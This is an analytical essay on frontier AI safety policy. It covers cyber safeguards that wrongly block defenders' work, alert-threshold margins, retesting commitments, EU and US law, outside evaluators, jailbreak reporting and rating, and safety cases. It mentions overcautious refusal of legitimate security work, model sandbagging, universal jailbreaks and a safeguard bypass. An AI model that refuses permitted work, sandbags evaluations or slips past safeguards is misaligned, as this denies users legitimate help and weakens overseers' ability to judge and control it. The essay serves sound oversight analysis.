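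In cybersecurity, blocking requests often hurts defenders most. Penetration testing, red-teaming, bug bounties and exploit development are ordinary work for security professionals, but Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block them until the company can better verify who is asking. It also blocks a large share of lower-risk requests, such as scans of publicly accessible systems. Anthropic does not intend to block debugging, but the classifier it added after the model's suspension flags harmless coding requests more often. If a blocked defender leaves a flaw unfixed and an attacker finds it with another model, the false alarm has contributed to the kind of harm the safeguards were meant to prevent.

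Users can report a false alarm only if they know about it. Fable 5 also launched with safeguards against its use in developing frontier language models, and users could not see when these took effect. After a backlash, including from AI safety experts, Anthropic made the safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

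Verified access can reduce these drawbacks. Anthropic now runs a programme that gives life science professionals models with looser safeguards for biology. But attackers can also claim to be professionals, as the operators of GTG-1002 did.

### How far below the threshold an alert belongs

An alert threshold deals with the second premise, that testers draw out as much ability as attackers can, and with the progress that developers make between tests. The right margin depends on four quantities, which an invented example can show. Suppose the capability threshold is a model that can complete hacking tasks that take an expert T hours. Attackers can get the model to complete tasks g times as long as testers can. The developer tests every i months, needs s months to prepare safeguards once the alert fires, and expects the length of task to double every d months. The alert should then fire at

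T / (g × 2^((i + s)/d))

The formula assumes the worst case, in which a model scores just under the alert threshold on a test. Progress then continues for i months until the next test and for s more months while the developer prepares. The table gives the alert threshold when T is 40 hours, g is 1.5 and s is two months.

| Length of task doubles every | Tests every 6 months | Tests every 3 months | Tests every month |
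|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.6 hours | 15.0 hours | 18.9 hours |
| 4 months | 6.7 hours | 11.2 hours | 15.9 hours |

More frequent tests allow a smaller margin, so fewer harmless models set off the alert. But even constant testing would not remove the margin, which also has to cover the elicitation gap and the time needed to prepare safeguards. With a six-month doubling time, the alert would still have to fire at about 21 hours.

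The margin works only if the forecast behind it is accurate. Suppose the developer assumes a doubling time of six months and sets the alert at 10.6 hours, but the true doubling time is four months. A model line that scores just below the alert on one test will reach the threshold in attackers' hands after 5.3 months, before the next test at six months. The formula also assumes smooth progress, but a single new model can make a large jump.

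Alerts add little burden if they lead only to closer testing. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for developers behind the frontier, sets its "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" on low-cost benchmarks. A model triggers no alert if it scores substantially lower than both human experts and the frontier models of early 2024. For a developer at the frontier, this alert would now go off every time, since its models already outscore experts on the virology questions. An alert is useful only while the test still distinguishes models that have just triggered it from models that are close to the real threshold.

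### Retesting, and the effort to match attackers

Outsiders keep building better tools for a released model, so retesting it also fixes the problem with the second premise. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's policy, one of the twelve. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

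Anthropic scored 100 per cent on how often it tests, because it was the only developer to set both a time interval and an amount of additional computing power after which it must test again. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. If performance doubles every four months, a sixfold rise takes more than ten months, so the three-month deadline would nearly always come first. Microsoft promised to retest at least every six months, partly to measure what fine-tuning and new tools had added. Seven of the twelve developers scored 10 per cent or less.

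A retest done on time can still miss the danger if the testers use the same tools as before. Ten of the twelve developers scored 10 per cent or less on monitoring changes outside the company, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper elicitation. Retesting also does little good once a model's weights are public.

One criterion directly relevant to the second premise is how well a developer justifies its claim that its elicitation is comprehensive enough to match that of people who might misuse the model.

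| Developer | Score on matching elicitation to attackers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| Five of the twelve | 0% |

OpenAI earned its score by describing several elicitation methods in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that testers must match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities such as a number of attempts or a budget.

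These scores are for written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues say they did not assess whether the processes work. OpenAI's score of 90 per cent therefore doesn't measure how close its testers come to an attacker's results. Wei and colleagues examined actual evaluations and found that OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini left out several cheap methods. The scores of zero are more informative, because a developer that doesn't mention attackers' effort gives no reason to believe that it matches that effort. The assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its scores don't apply to the company's February 2026 rewrite.

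### What the law requires

The European Union asks for the most. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has requirements on all three of the measures just described:

- On elicitation, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Examples include fine-tuning, better tools and more computing time.
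- On margins, signatories must judge whether a risk is acceptable by using defined tiers with safety margins built in, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, which is the kind of forecast that the formula for an alert threshold needs.
- On retesting, signatories must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points that they define by time, computing power, user access or similar measures. They must carry out a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. They must also review the whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, an incident suggests that the risk is unacceptable or their safeguards have become much less effective.

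The Code leaves the size of the margin and the dates of the lighter tests largely to the developer. But it requires developers to justify their choices and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, so the office can question those choices. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording based mainly on the Code, which should make the paperwork cheaper for smaller companies.

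California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. They must describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and update the framework at least once a year or when they change it materially, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A developer could make the yearly update without retesting any model, because the requirement applies to the document. A developer that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation.

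The law sets no minimum for elicitation or margins. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply by declaring that it does essentially nothing about these risks, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group advocates stricter rules, but its point about incentives is sound, because fining a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less.

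New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation described the bill as going further than SB 53 by requiring companies to have reasonable safety protocols. Under such a requirement, a court could reject a policy of doing nothing, but developers and regulators would still have to use guidance or lawsuits to settle how many attempts to allow per task, how wide a margin to leave and when to test again.

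### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can fix problems with any of the four premises about capability, because they may choose better tasks, try harder or notice signs of sandbagging. They also have less to gain from a low score than the developer does. They can help with the fifth premise too, as when AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and OpenAI fixed the problem before release.

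Most developers commit to little outside scrutiny. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 25 per cent for letting third parties vet its evaluation methods. All twelve scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to whether it had followed its procedures. G42 promised annual audits of compliance with its framework. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that five developers had fuller frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

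Strong safeguards can make it harder for outsiders to test a model independently. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent in independent tests affected by Anthropic's safeguards. On another test, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6 per cent on those that the safeguards sent to Claude Opus 4.8. Scores affected by safeguards describe the product that customers use, but a capability trigger requires the score of the underlying model, which outsiders can measure only if the developer gives them access to it without the safeguards.

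Anthropic has promised designated US government agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, before a broad release. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Wider access takes time before a launch and creates another way for weights or hazardous results to leak. It also doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed.

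### Jailbreak reports and a common scale

Bug bounties and customer monitoring repair the fifth and sixth premises after release by giving the developer a reason to act on each failure discovered. Both depend on several steps succeeding in turn. If, for example, friendly researchers find 80 per cent of serious jailbreaks before attackers do and report 70 per cent of those, and the developer recognises 90 per cent of the reported ones as serious, the trigger fires in time for only about half of all serious jailbreaks.

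Reporting may be the weakest step. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

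Developers also need a way to decide which reports are serious. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The draft uses four scores, each from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

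| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or large infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

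The first two scores measure severity, the other two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating. A jailbreak that anyone can look up and use still falls outside the scale if it gives attackers nothing new, and the developer should handle it through its ordinary policies.

By this standard, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably not have rated highly. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. That suggests a capability gain of zero, unless the bypass also worked on harder targets. A universal jailbreak for the same model could score three for both gain and scope. But if only a state-sponsored team had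 the resources to find it, it would score zero for ease of discovery, even though such a team may be the most dangerous attacker. The floor set by capability gain should limit how far that zero lowers the overall rating.

The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so a universal jailbreak for biology would get no rating. It is also of little use for assessing an operation like GTG-1002, which gained more in size than in new abilities.

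A high rating also doesn't restrict a model by itself. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the scores are meant to help organisations decide what to fix first. Anthropic's earlier proposal was closer to a trigger, because in it Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

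The baseline for capability gain rises as other models improve. Anthropic's draft scale, published in July and very similar to the Forum's, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

That makes sense for a flaw that defenders can now find too. The result is less reassuring when the baseline moves because another developer has weak safeguards. If attackers can get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $58, a jailbreak of a better-protected model may offer no capability gain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced a different kind of standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines attacks that every frontier model should withstand. A developer can't meet it by pointing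 to a competitor that fails, though attackers who adapt can still get past a model that passes.

### Fixed thresholds against argued cases

With all of these measures, someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Developers increasingly base that decision on a written argument, such as a safety case or a risk report, instead of a test score fixed in advance.

Defenders of this approach argue that no test chosen before anyone has seen the model can settle whether it has crossed a threshold. The saturated virology questions and METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol both support this view. A trigger tied to one number would have made the release decision depend on such an accident of measurement. A written argument can combine several weak pieces of evidence and cover risks that nobody had listed. Requiring one can also make the developer responsible for showing that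 the model is safe, so that missing evidence counts against release.

Critics reply that a judgement is easier to bend than a number, particularly when the people making it want to release the model. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. No developer scored above 10 per cent on setting measurable standards for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. They also cite xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and its results on cyber evaluations exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, released in August, no longer contained them. The thresholds did not prevent the release, but because the draft had specified them, outsiders could see that they had been removed.

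METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some support to each side. Because Anthropic had written out its reasoning in February, METR could identify the staff survey as the weak step. A score alone would have given METR less to examine. But the August review also shows how much discretion a judgement leaves. In it, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a threshold that the company did not declare met until November.

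A numerical threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress, didn't settle that case either. A developer can change whether such a threshold is met by choosing the baseline or scoring rule after it has seen the results. Fixing those choices before the test would remove much of that freedom. The developer could still depart from the number if it proved misleading, but it would have to publish its reasons and let an outside evaluator with full access publish a reply. This would keep most of the flexibility that defenders want and make any departure public. It would also slow some releases, and it requires independence for outside evaluators, which none of the twelve frameworks promised.

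Competitor clauses, which let a developer relax its requirements because of what rivals do, weaken both approaches. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". OpenAI has a similar clause, and Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

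Suppose that five developers offer equally helpful models, and that attackers succeed in 20 per cent of attempts with any one of the models but would succeed in only 5 per cent with none. Removing one model would not lower the success rate, because attackers would switch to another, so each developer can truthfully report that its own release adds no risk. Yet together the five releases have quadrupled the success rate without any trigger firing. Anthropic argues for such clauses on the grounds that a careful developer who stops alone leaves development to careless ones. That is reasonable for any single release, but the argument applies to all five developers at once, so the clauses are most likely to prevent triggers from firing when several companies have crossed the same threshold.
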